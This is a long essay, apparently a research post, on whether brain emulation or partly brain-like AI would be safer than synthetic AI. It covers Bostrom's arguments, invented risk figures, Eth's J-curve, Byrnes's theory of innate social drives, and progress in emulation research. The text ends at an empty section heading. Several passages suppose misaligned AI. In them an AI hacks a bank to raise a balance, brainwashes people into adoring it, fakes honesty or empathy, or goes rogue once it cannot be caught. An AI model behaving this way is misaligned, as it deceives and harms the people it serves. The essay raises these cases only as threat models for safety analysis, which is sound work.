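*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience might help with AI safety, credits Bostrom with three reasons why detailed brain simulations are a safer path. In *Superintelligence* (pp. 242–243), he called them "putative advantages" and gave a counterargument to each.

Emulations might be easier to understand than synthetic AI, because people have long experience of human strengths and weaknesses. Bostrom found this plausible for an unmodified emulation. But knowing what a person can do is not enough to predict how that person's mind will respond to changes meant to improve it, and he thought a carefully designed AI might be just as predictable under modification. His objection does not defeat Salamon's plan if the emulations are only sped up and copied, not modified. She also warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

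Emulations might also inherit human motives. Bostrom replied that this could require a very accurate copy, and that even a perfect copy might not be safe, because people can be selfish and cruel. It is hard to predict how a virtuous person would act after becoming superhumanly intelligent and getting a chance to rule the world. He granted that emulations would be more likely than other AI to have human-like motives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* responds that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. An emulated person with ordinary faults may be a poor ruler, but still a better one than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

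A greater difficulty is that a population's motives can change even if every copy is accurate. Hanson's 1994 example was an emulated lawyer who agrees to copy herself as long as each copy can earn enough to find life worth living. If even a few lawyers think this way, wages fall to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of one woman. Over time, minds that like copying themselves outnumber those that do not. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined similar pressures favouring groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. At a 2019 workshop summarized in Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn asked what would happen if an emulation could gain some other advantage by giving up part of its humanity. Choosing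 kind people to scan would not prevent any of this, so somebody would also have to limit copying and modification.

The last supposed advantage is a slower takeoff, which would give people more time to respond. Bostrom saw some reasons to expect this. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less spare hardware for them to exploit at once. They might also surpass humanity only in speed and numbers, while an AI could use all the available computers to form a single greater intellect. But he was not sure that takeoff would be slower, and he noted that a slow takeoff makes later competition between several powers more likely, which he doubted was desirable. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading-group session on this chapter, suggests that emulation might even bring more abrupt progress. An emulation that is almost right may be useless, and Hanson expected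 most of these to go mad or attempt suicide. The last correction to the model could then produce a productive worker that its owners can copy.

### The second transition

Even if emulations arrive safely, the danger from AI remains. Bostrom (p. 243) expected mature AI to be more powerful than emulation, because designers could leave out parts of the brain that are useless to software and let programs pass skills directly to one another. AI would make emulations obsolete for most purposes, but not the other way round. Developing emulations first therefore means facing two dangerous transitions, compared with possibly only one if AI comes first.

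Let p1 be the chance of an existential catastrophe when emulations arrive, and p2 the chance of one when AI arrives later, given that humanity survived the first transition. In note 24 to chapter 14, Bostrom gives the total risk as

p1 + (1 − p1)p2.

The factor (1 − p1) is there because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 25 percent if AI comes first, and that the arrival of emulations carries a risk of 5 percent. If emulations then reduce the risk from AI to 10 percent, the total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5 percent, and starting with emulations is much safer. If they reduce it only to 22 percent, the total is 25.9 percent, slightly worse than starting with AI. The two orders are equally risky when emulations reduce the risk from AI to about 21 percent.

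How much emulations must help depends heavily on how dangerous AI would have been without them. With p1 still at 5 percent, the break-even points are:

| Risk if AI comes first | p2 must be below | Reduction needed in the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.1% | 82% |
| 25% | 21.1% | 16% |
| 80% | 78.9% | 1% |

Someone who thinks people will probably lose control of AI should accept the extra transition to emulations even if it makes the later arrival of AI only slightly safer. The improvement has to be very large only if AI would otherwise be hardly more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, as in the first row.

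Bostrom (p. 244) gave several reasons to think emulations would lower p2. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to the AI in ability than living people are. He gave this little weight because the gap could still be wide, though it would matter more if the emulations were also cleverer than most people. A careful project with a six-month lead could also run its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, giving them fifty thousand subjective years to work on the control problem before rival emulations appeared. He concluded that emulations would probably reduce the risk from AI, but that it was "very unclear" how the total risk would compare.

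These gains are not guaranteed, because emulations can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which Shulman asked Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years within eight hours, then splitting into a million copies, each running a thousand times as fast as a person. Shulman doubted that such a group would need more than a month to build superhuman AI. If he was right, the second transition could follow the first almost immediately, and the outcome would depend on what the emulations chose to work on.

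Hanson did not expect the leading project to be much more than a year ahead, because information leaks and success attracts investors. A year's lead would still give emulations running at a thousand times human speed a thousand years of thought. But he expected the leader to spend that time making emulations cheaper so that it could sell them, which would not help solve the control problem. Shulman imagined a government that scans a few loyal experts, runs millions of copies, and regularly restores them from saved states to keep their aims from drifting. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He also compared such a project to one run by an economically powerful Stalin.

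Hanson and Shulman's disagreement affects both p1 and p2. A market of competing emulations makes it harder for anyone to seize power, which may lower p1, but it leaves many groups racing to build AI, which raises p2. A single group in control could take as long as it liked to build AI, which would lower p2, but it could also impose a permanent tyranny, a risk that counts toward p1. Combining the low p1 of Hanson's world with the low p2 of Shulman's therefore makes emulation look safer than either of their arguments supports.

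### When Bostrom would favour emulation

Bostrom (p. 245) thought that promoting emulation was most attractive to someone who

- is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI, about several powers competing afterwards, or about the second transition;
- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes;
- wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

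The condition about timing matters because extra funding can bring emulation first only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly earlier. The condition about wanting superintelligence neither early nor late reflects how much laborious work emulation needs. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so funding it would make a difference mainly if every kind of machine intelligence came fairly late. That might suit someone who wants superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes but fears triggering it before anybody can control it.

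By 2026 the timing condition had almost certainly failed, since AI was advancing much faster than emulation. Salamon had mentioned a way around this, which was to use a partly controlled AI to develop emulations that would then work on more advanced AI. Emulation would no longer have to come first, but people would have to control an AI that could solve scanning and neuroscience problems they could not solve themselves, and hold back anything stronger until the emulations were ready.

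## Would a partly brain-like AI keep human values?

An accurate emulation of a kind person would start out kind, while a program that borrows only the idea of learning from reward need not care about anyone. Writers on AI risk disagree about how closely an AI must copy the brain before it begins to have human motives. If it gains them gradually as the copy becomes more complete, a partial copy would have some of them, and brain-inspired AI could be safer than synthetic AI. But if human motives appear only when the copy is almost complete, engineers who stop halfway would build a system that has the brain's messy design but lacks human kindness. Bostrom leaned towards the second view when he wrote that neuromorphic AI would not have human motives by default.

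### Eth's J-curve

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, turned Bostrom's ranking into a graph of expected safety against how closely a design resembles the human brain. The graph adds together two effects. The first lowers safety steadily as designs become more brain-like, because such designs tend to be messier and therefore harder to align with whatever values their makers choose. The second raises safety steeply, but only near full emulation, where the machine is so like a person that it contains human values. The sum is a J-shaped curve, with moderate safety for synthetic AI, the lowest for neuromorphic AI and the highest for emulation.

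Eth drew the curve from argument and had no data for either line. To see what it depends on, let s be the similarity to the brain, from 0 for a design that owes the brain nothing to 1 for a faithful emulation. Safety compared with synthetic AI is then

S(s) = V(s) − m·s,

where V(s) is the safety gained from human values and m·s is the safety lost to messiness. Suppose that at full similarity messiness costs 30 points and human values are worth 50. These figures are invented, but they show how much the shape of V matters:

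| How human values arrive | No similarity | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, V = 50s⁴ | 0 | −12 | +20 |
| In proportion, V = 50s | 0 | +10 | +20 |
| Early, V = 50√s | 0 | +20 | +20 |

Only the top row gives a J. In the other two rows, the half-copy is safer than synthetic AI even though it is just as messy. Eth called Bostrom's reasoning "straightforward and sensible" and took from it the claim that neuromorphic AI would lack safeguards such as compassion, which amounts to assuming the top row.

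Eth's own argument that minor mistakes in an emulation might be tolerable, because the brain is resilient to small disturbances, fits the graph badly. If he is right, the values line should be nearly level at the far right and drop steeply further to the left. If the drop comes just short of a perfect copy, Bostrom's ranking still holds. If a crude copy is enough to keep most of a person's values, many brain-inspired designs would be on the safe side of the drop.

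The graph also represents similarity as a single quantity, s. A machine that copied the brain's visual system could have the same s as one that copied its circuits for affection, but nobody would expect them to have the same motives.

### An uploaded crow

One LessWrong commenter defended the gradual view, arguing that values that are not precisely human can still have some worth from a human point of view. The commenter would rather see an uploaded crow brain, with much more memory and computing power, improve itself into a superintelligence than see "an arbitrary powerful optimization process" do so.

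There is some reason to prefer a crow to an optimizer built to maximize a single quantity. Crows, like people, are animals with many competing drives, most of which can be satisfied for a while. A crow that has eaten stops looking for food, whereas the optimizer always seeks more of its quantity and may have no other goal. If partial similarity to human values counts for something, this difference favors the crow.

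The commenter also thought that working towards a relatively safe neuromorphic AI could be worth more than Friendly AI research, even if the neuromorphic route would very probably end in catastrophe. This could be true if Friendly AI is hard enough to design, because a small chance of a tolerable outcome is better than an even smaller chance of an excellent one.

Another commenter replied that tampering with even a human brain to make it more intelligent was probably "a very bad idea". The commenter argued that an upload is special because it starts with human values, while any other technology breaks them. On this view, what matters is how much of the original value survives self-improvement. The commenter allowed one exception, that a modified human might use its abilities to build a safe AI that protected that human's slightly altered values. Some drift would then be acceptable to avoid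 extinction.

This reply shows that a crow's good values may not last, not that they are worthless at the start, and the same problem affects any emulation that someone modifies. The crow also gives little support to neuromorphic AI for two further reasons. First, Bostrom compared neuromorphic AI with synthetic AI that its designers would usually understand, not with an arbitrary optimizer, and a person could prefer the crow to the optimizer but prefer a carefully designed AI to both. Second, an uploaded crow is a complete copy of a small brain, so it keeps all of a crow's drives, while an incomplete copy of a human brain may have lost the parts that matter for human values.

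*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the gradual view much further. It counts coarse brain simulations and neuromorphic AI among the minds that would solve the alignment problem "by avoiding" it, provided they arrive before other general AI. Its definition requires a coarse simulation to capture enough of the brain's functional architecture to behave intelligently, but that may not include the architecture that produces compassion. One commenter on the post instead saw the possibility of neuromorphic AI as a reason to do alignment work on it.

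### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed an account of where in the brain human motives come from. Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, explains it in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems by whether a region has to learn its job from scratch.

The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and evolution set most of its rules. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) locates innate drives in this subsystem, such as those that make pain bad and food good when a person is hungry. In reinforcement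 learning terms, it supplies the reward.

Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning systems but different rewards. A young squirrel's brain rewards attention to acorns, so the squirrel learns to bury nuts, while a child's brain rewards attention to faces and voices, so the child learns to talk, cooperate and deceive. Similarly, one learning program can master chess or Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

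The hard part of the theory is explaining how simple, fixed rules can respond to ideas that a person has learned. Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The brainstem has no concept of a scientist, so Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Each one begins with inputs from many neurons, keeps the inputs that improve its predictions and weakens the rest. In time, the neurons that represent an admired colleague can trigger a reaction that evolved before there were scientists.

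If Byrnes is right, copying only the Learning Subsystem would produce competence without social instincts. The machine would still need some drives to become intelligent. Byrnes suggests curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to human speech, but he doubts that compassion or guilt is necessary. Its makers could also reward it for anything else they wanted, such as increasing a company's bank balance. This would work well at first, but once the machine was clever enough, it would raise the balance by hacking the bank.

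Engineers have good reasons to copy the learning part first. It has a fairly uniform structure and produces most of what people call intelligence, whereas the steering part is a collection of special-purpose rules. Kurzweil, for example, proposed building AI from millions of copies of one pattern recognizer in the neocortex. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who also wants to model AI on the cortex, has argued that such an AI would not be dangerous because a cortex has no drives of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to run a cortex by itself, so the AI's safety depends on the drives that people attach to it.

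On this account, what a partial copy of the brain inherits depends on which part its makers copied, so Eth's horizontal axis measures the wrong thing. A machine that copied nine-tenths of the brain by volume could have no human social motives, while a synthetic learner attached to a faithful copy of the remaining tenth might have some. Neither a J-curve nor a steady rise therefore describes the general case.

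Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", though several findings fit its outline. In 2023 Fei Chen's team reported that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, as one would expect if evolution had built many specific rules into those regions and left the cortex to learn. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and prompts the animal to seek company. Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something learned. Dopamine neurons in a young bird's brain respond to how closely each note matches its memory of a tutor's song, and this correction stops when the bird sings to a mate. None of these findings shows that Thought Assessors exist, or that compassion works as Byrnes describes. Marblestone thinks testing the theory would take very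 large brain-mapping projects.

Some people who have debated Byrnes think he overstates the role of innate drives. They think people learn their values mostly from others, so an AI would need an alien cultural history to acquire truly alien values. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a possible mechanism. People constantly simulate one another to get along, and simulating someone may itself make satisfying their wishes feel good. If so, an AI would become kinder as it got better at modelling people, and a partly brain-like AI could acquire human concern without a copy of any particular brain circuit for it.

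### Intelligence without the usual social instincts

Human cases partly test these ideas. Byrnes's main example is the high-functioning sociopath, who can understand science and other people, carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about justice correctly, but is not moved by any of it. An AI with the same abilities would count as generally intelligent. In *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weakness in two drives, one that rewards seeing other people happy and one that rewards gaining their approval. He suspects that the urge to dominate comes from a separate drive, which may remain strong in sociopaths.

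Skilled manipulators model other people very well, which counts against the idea that modelling people is enough to make someone care about them. Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy, after which they had mainly become better at faking it.

Byrnes also mentions a patient known as S.M., who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions but is still generally intelligent. Her case shows that a person can be intelligent without most of these emotions, but not that the emotions originate in the Steering Subsystem, because Byrnes assigns the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem. He adds that autistic people can be highly capable with social drives that differ from those of most people. Having different social drives does not mean lacking a conscience.

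The evidence is a limited guide to machines because Byrnes draws partly on sociopaths he has known. Even they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. They also grew up among other people and have roughly the same power as everyone else. An AI with no social drives would lack these restraints.

Sociopaths also pose a problem for the right-hand end of Eth's curve. A sociopath's brain is far closer to a typical human brain than any neuromorphic AI would be, yet a difference in a few drives can remove much of what makes a person safe to live with. Eth recognized that an emulation has human values only to the extent that the person scanned had them. The example of sociopaths suggests that a copy could also be accurate almost everywhere and still fail in the few places that matter most.

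### Building the drives in

If compassion depends on specific circuits, engineers might be able to work out what those circuits do and write an equivalent reward into an AI. Byrnes has worked on this for several years. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts four of the relevant human rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about oneself:

| | Friend or idol | Enemy |
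|---|---|---|
| Not thinking about oneself | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer |
| Thinking about oneself | Approval: wanting them to like and admire oneself | Provocation: wanting to pick fights with them |

Byrnes would give an AI the sympathy and approval rewards and probably leave out the two hostile ones. Leaving them out may not be simple, though. People seem to understand other people's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so a machine with no capacity for spite might misread spiteful people.

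Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful machine, because the surest way to make everyone feel happy might be to strap them to tables and drug them. Byrnes hopes that a desire for approval would counteract this by making the machine proud to follow norms and respect what people want. But that desire could also lead a superintelligence to brainwash people into adoring it. He does not know what balance between sympathy and the desire for approval would be safe.

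Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), examines three ways that giving an AI human-like social drives could fail to align it. The AI might exclude people from its moral concern, as most people exclude bacteria, or extend that concern to teddy bears and spend its resources on their welfare. Its desire for a particular future might gradually override its honesty and respect for norms. Those virtues might also depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence.

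In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work written at the end of 2025, Byrnes called the balance of power his biggest concern about this approach. Human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody is too powerful. These conditions might have to hold for as long as the machine runs, not just during training. A person tempted to lie often imagines being caught, but a superintelligence could be certain that it would never be caught. But many people take pride in honesty even when a lie would be safe, and Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a large difference in power, though only in certain kinds of mind. The same concern applies to a perfect emulation running a thousand times faster than everybody around it.

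The most hopeful version of Byrnes's plan begins with an AI that dislikes being confused. He distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. A child may become an expert on Disney princesses because admired older children at school are experts, or because the child loves the films. He thinks the second is a better model for honesty. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval might learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest, but one that enjoyed finding things out might come to take pride in sharing the truth. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and would ask it for advice about the dangers of superintelligence. He expects even this plan to fail, but considers the alternatives worse.

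The main argument for continuing is that some people turn out wise and kind, so at least one arrangement of drives can produce such a mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed to maternal instinct, which lets a baby control a much more capable mother. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests that neuroscientists could turn this into a research programme by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He warns that even a complete understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

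Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, questions whether an AI needs human-like drives at all. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that its motives need only produce safe behaviour whenever it has an opportunity to go rogue. A strange but firm refusal to deceive people would be enough. He acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might find harmful plans that its prohibitions don't rule out. But if he is right, a design can be safe without human values, and the values line in Eth's graph leaves out another source of safety.

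### Choosing what to copy

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes copying the brain selectively. It reviews eight ways neuroscience might help. The one closest to Byrnes's work is inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain data and comparisons between species. Several of the others do not require a machine to inherit human motives. For example, researchers could build detailed models of animal vision to make artificial vision harder to fool, or adapt methods for studying brains to examine artificial networks. Those adapted methods would make messiness less of a drawback in Eth's graph, whatever the machine's values were.

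According to the survey, a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its prejudices along with its strengths, and even a copy of Gandhi might behave differently in new circumstances, as identical twins do. The survey therefore recommends reproducing useful properties, such as cooperation and the ability to understand other minds, and avoiding the known faults. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, makes a similar recommendation but concedes that many of the most relevant aspects of cognition are "poorly characterized".

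*NeuroAI for AI Safety* acknowledges that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain are critical to safety, which is a serious obstacle to copying only some of them. It also acknowledges that researchers who study only the brain's general algorithms may miss crucial details. An AI that copied the human ability to understand other minds, but not whatever makes people care about them, would be better at manipulating people. The paper concedes that some approaches could increase the risk, and a summary of it on LessWrong concedes that neuroscience has historically moved "far too slowly" to influence AI.

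Others hope that a rough copy of a whole brain will be good enough. Rao (2024), in *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports on a meeting of about sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley. The programme included "lo-fi" approaches to emulation and a talk on how an emulation's values might drift. One project aimed to copy living organisms by modelling their behaviour precisely, and to develop a Turing test for the copies. Such a test would have to be very demanding to judge a copy's values, because a psychopath who has learned to fake empathy can behave like a kind person while someone is watching.

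## Does research on emulating brains produce brain-inspired AI first?

If Bostrom was right that partial copies of the brain make the most dangerous AI, people who fund emulation research need to know how likely it is to produce such an AI. Bostrom expected researchers trying to emulate a brain to collect a lot of data on its anatomy and build much better models of the cortex. He saw "a good chance" (p. 237) that this would make brain-inspired AI possible before anyone completed an emulation.

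### How a push for emulation could backfire

Bostrom used the term "technology coupling", which he credited to Carl Shulman, for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to another. The first may be a necessary precursor of the second, or the second may be such an obvious next step that somebody is bound to take it. Couplings complicate differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If a protective technology can be reached only by first developing a very dangerous one, a government that speeds up this work will face the danger sooner. Bostrom therefore advised considering which other technologies a desired technology would lead to before pursuing it (p. 237).

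The invented figures used earlier for the two transitions put the risk of catastrophe at 14.5 percent if emulations come first and 25 percent if synthetic AI does. Suppose the risk is 40 percent if brain-inspired AI comes first, and let q be the chance that a push for emulation produces brain-inspired AI instead. The risk of pushing is then

0.145(1 − q) + 0.40q.

This equals the 25 percent risk of leaving synthetic AI to arrive by itself when

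q = (0.25 − 0.145) / (0.40 − 0.145) ≈ 0.41.

If the chance of spillover is above about 41 percent, aiming for emulation makes a catastrophe more likely than settling for synthetic AI, even though emulation is the best of the three outcomes. The threshold depends on how dangerous brain-inspired AI is. If its risk is 30 percent, aiming for emulation increases the overall risk only when the chance of spillover exceeds 68 percent, but if its risk is 80 percent, a 16 percent chance is enough. If brain-inspired AI is no more dangerous than synthetic AI, aiming for emulation is never riskier than settling for synthetic AI, however likely spillover is.

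The push may also change nothing. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that synthetic AI arrives first whatever anyone does, and a 10 percent chance each for emulations and brain-inspired AI. The total risk is then 25.45 percent, slightly above the 25 percent risk of doing nothing, because brain-inspired AI arrives first in half of the cases where the push makes a difference, and the threshold is 41 percent. Brain-inspired AI might also arrive first without any push. A 30 percent chance of that would raise the risk of doing nothing to 29.5 percent and the threshold to 59 percent. A funder who believes that others are already copying the brain can therefore tolerate more spillover.

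Bostrom did not estimate q, and he called the degree of coupling "debatable" (p. 237). Emulating a brain does not require a theory of how people think, so a team could in principle complete an emulation without learning much that an AI designer could use. Kurzweil's view implies a q close to 1, since he expected uploading to depend on first building a working functional simulation.

### The debate before 2015

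Researchers at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, were discussing this problem some years before his book appeared. One participant wrote on LessWrong that people at both institutes tended to prefer that emulations arrive before AI designed from scratch, but were much less sure that anybody should speed emulation up. One reason was a suggestion by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before the first emulation. In that case, faster scanning would mostly make AI arrive sooner and be more brain-like.

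The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit and published a short report. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. They expected brain-inspired AI to come before emulation, but the deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. They also gave only about a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected these opinions. When a reader pointed out that the timing argument also counted against speeding up ordinary AI research, Luke Muehlhauser agreed.

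Another reader questioned why brain-inspired AI should come first. Models of single neurons would certainly arrive before whole emulations, but going from a neuron to a mind might be as hard as going from a transistor to an ordinary AI. Someone answered that evolution had already optimized neurons for building intelligence, and that engineers can learn from the brain how to arrange them. The brain's simpler subsystems would also be ready before the whole. This explains why partial models would come first, but not why a model of one subsystem would be generally intelligent.

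A similar argument arose over OpenWorm, a project launched in 2011 to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans* in detail. A critic told one of its members that brain-inspired AI was probably harder to make provably safe, and that he would rather see mathematically cleaner methods advance. Another commenter replied that simulating cells could not produce a sudden superintelligence, because programs that arrived earlier would run on weaker computers and progress would therefore be gradual. The commenter also said that an AI meant to prevent suffering needs an account of what suffering is, which will have to come partly from neurobiology. The critic agreed that a gradual transition was likely but did not find it reassuring. He compared unpredictable AI to a pistol that fires tactical nuclear weapons and has a one in six chance of firing in a random direction, and argued that giving people time to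 get used to it would not make its aim more reliable.

Bostrom thought it was probably better to promote scanning than computational models of neurons (chapter 14, note 26). A good model is easier to turn into AI because it describes what the brain's wiring does, while a scan records only the wiring. Good scanners would also let many different people become emulations early on, and would make computing power the likelier bottleneck, which would slow the takeoff. He added in note 28 that if emulation was not already close to arriving before AI, extra money might do little except stimulate brain-inspired AI.

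### What AI has taken from biology

Bostrom's main evidence for the coupling was historical (pp. 237–238). Work on the anatomy of nerves inspired artificial neurons, and behaviourist psychology inspired reinforcement learning. He also listed genetic algorithms based on evolution, swarm methods based on insect colonies, artificial immune systems, and robot controllers modelled on animal movement. Theories of perception and motor planning suggested several ways of dividing an AI into layers.

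Most of these ideas came from watching animals or thinking about evolution. Artificial neurons are the only item that Bostrom traced to neuroanatomy. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published that drastically simplified model in 1943, long before anyone could map a neural circuit in detail. The list is good evidence that AI researchers borrow from biology, but it does little to show that they need the kind of data emulation projects collect.

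Later transfers were similarly loose. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, go back to recordings from the visual cortex of cats around 1960. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences. Its developers compared this to replay in the hippocampus, but an AI researcher had introduced the technique in the early 1990s. The roundworm's nervous system inspired "liquid" neural networks, whose inventors founded a company to develop them. Neuroscientists have also borrowed from AI, using the learning method behind TD-Gammon to help explain the signals of dopamine neurons. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, came from work on machine translation. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb commented that nervous systems "aren't wired up like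 that at all".

This record could mean that AI developers have little left to learn from the brain, or that neuroscientists have not yet discovered what would help AI developers. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2026) agreed that little had passed from neuroscience to AI, but thought this was because neuroscience is hard and had not progressed very far. If so, the record is weak evidence of what would happen during a successful emulation project, because such a project would have to remove the obstacle that had kept transfers rare.

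### The state of brain emulation

The authors of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on emulation. They compared progress in five species:

| Species | Activity recorded | Connections mapped | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About half of its neurons | About ten datasets from different worms | Basic movement in a simulated body |
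| Larval zebrafish | About 80 percent of the brain | Several whole-brain scans, still in reconstruction | Particular circuits, such as one for eye position |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | A whole female brain and a male central nervous system | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, 1 percent of the brain | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
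| Human | Tiny areas, in patients | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Simplified networks approaching human size |

In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes a cheaper method that swells the tissue until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Scanning a human brain this way might cost about $4 billion, but would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year.

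Neuroscientists know much less about how the parts of a brain behave than about how they connect. In one experiment on the worm, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effects on others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Most models also leave out learning. They simulate how neurons respond from one moment to the next but keep the strength of every connection fixed. According to the memo, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. To emulate learning, researchers need the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. They cannot watch this happen in an intact brain, because the methods that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. The memo predicts that these rules will be much the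 same in everyone, so scientists might have to discover them only once.

A wiring map describes only one brain, but a general account of how brains learn would interest AI developers as well as emulation researchers, and it is the largest piece of emulation still missing. An emulation project could therefore produce little of use to AI developers for years, then a great deal shortly before it succeeded.

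In 2026 the most visible progress was in fruit flies. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a public map of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and others. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, described how developers quickly turned the map into networks that played Doom, parked cars and traded Bitcoin. This is a small example of spillover, since a dataset made for neuroscience was used for AI within weeks. But the demonstrations do not show that a fly's wiring is especially good for any task, because almost any network will press buttons if a programmer connects its outputs to a game. A more useful test would compare the fly networks with a conventional network of the same size.

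In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fly's brain that controlled a simulated body. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on the suffering of digital minds, treats this as the first time a complete connectome had run on a computer and driven a body, and gives mice and humans as the next targets. The memo's author, however, wrote that faithfully emulating a whole organism remained out of reach even for the worm. The two assessments may rest on different standards. A researcher interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute said that scientists had not agreed on what would make an emulation good enough.

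Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guessed that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions by the late 2040s. He thought the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Schons also hopes for the kind of transfer that worried Bostrom. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he calls emulation a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

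### Flourish and the core algorithm

One company, Flourish, is trying to build brain-inspired AI directly. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relied on a Wired report. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors included Lux Capital and Alphabet's venture fund, GV. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Thomas Reardon, who had led work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising the money.

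Flourish wants to reduce AI's energy use. It says a server-grade graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. While other companies train larger models on more chips, Flourish is reverse-engineering real neurons, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), in the hope of running AI on about as much power as a laptop. Benson-Tilsen quotes a Flourish neuroscientist who wants data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. An AI built on that algorithm would count as neuromorphic by Bostrom's test, unless it also reproduced human values or the full range of human mental tendencies.

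Flourish's existence supports Bostrom's expectation that somebody would exploit good data on the brain. If an emulation project published a better way of measuring how synapses learn, Flourish, which has $500 million and an interest in the subject, would be ready to use it. But Flourish also shows that investors will pay for brain-inspired AI without any push for emulation. That makes brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive first anyway, so a funder of emulation can accept more spillover.

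The cortex may have no core algorithm. Kurzweil and Jeff Hawkins expected it to repeat one basic design, and Byrnes also thinks it runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. If they are wrong, Flourish will have to copy many special-purpose mechanisms, and the link between emulation research and brain-inspired AI will be weaker because no single discovery will help much.

### Harmful until it succeeds

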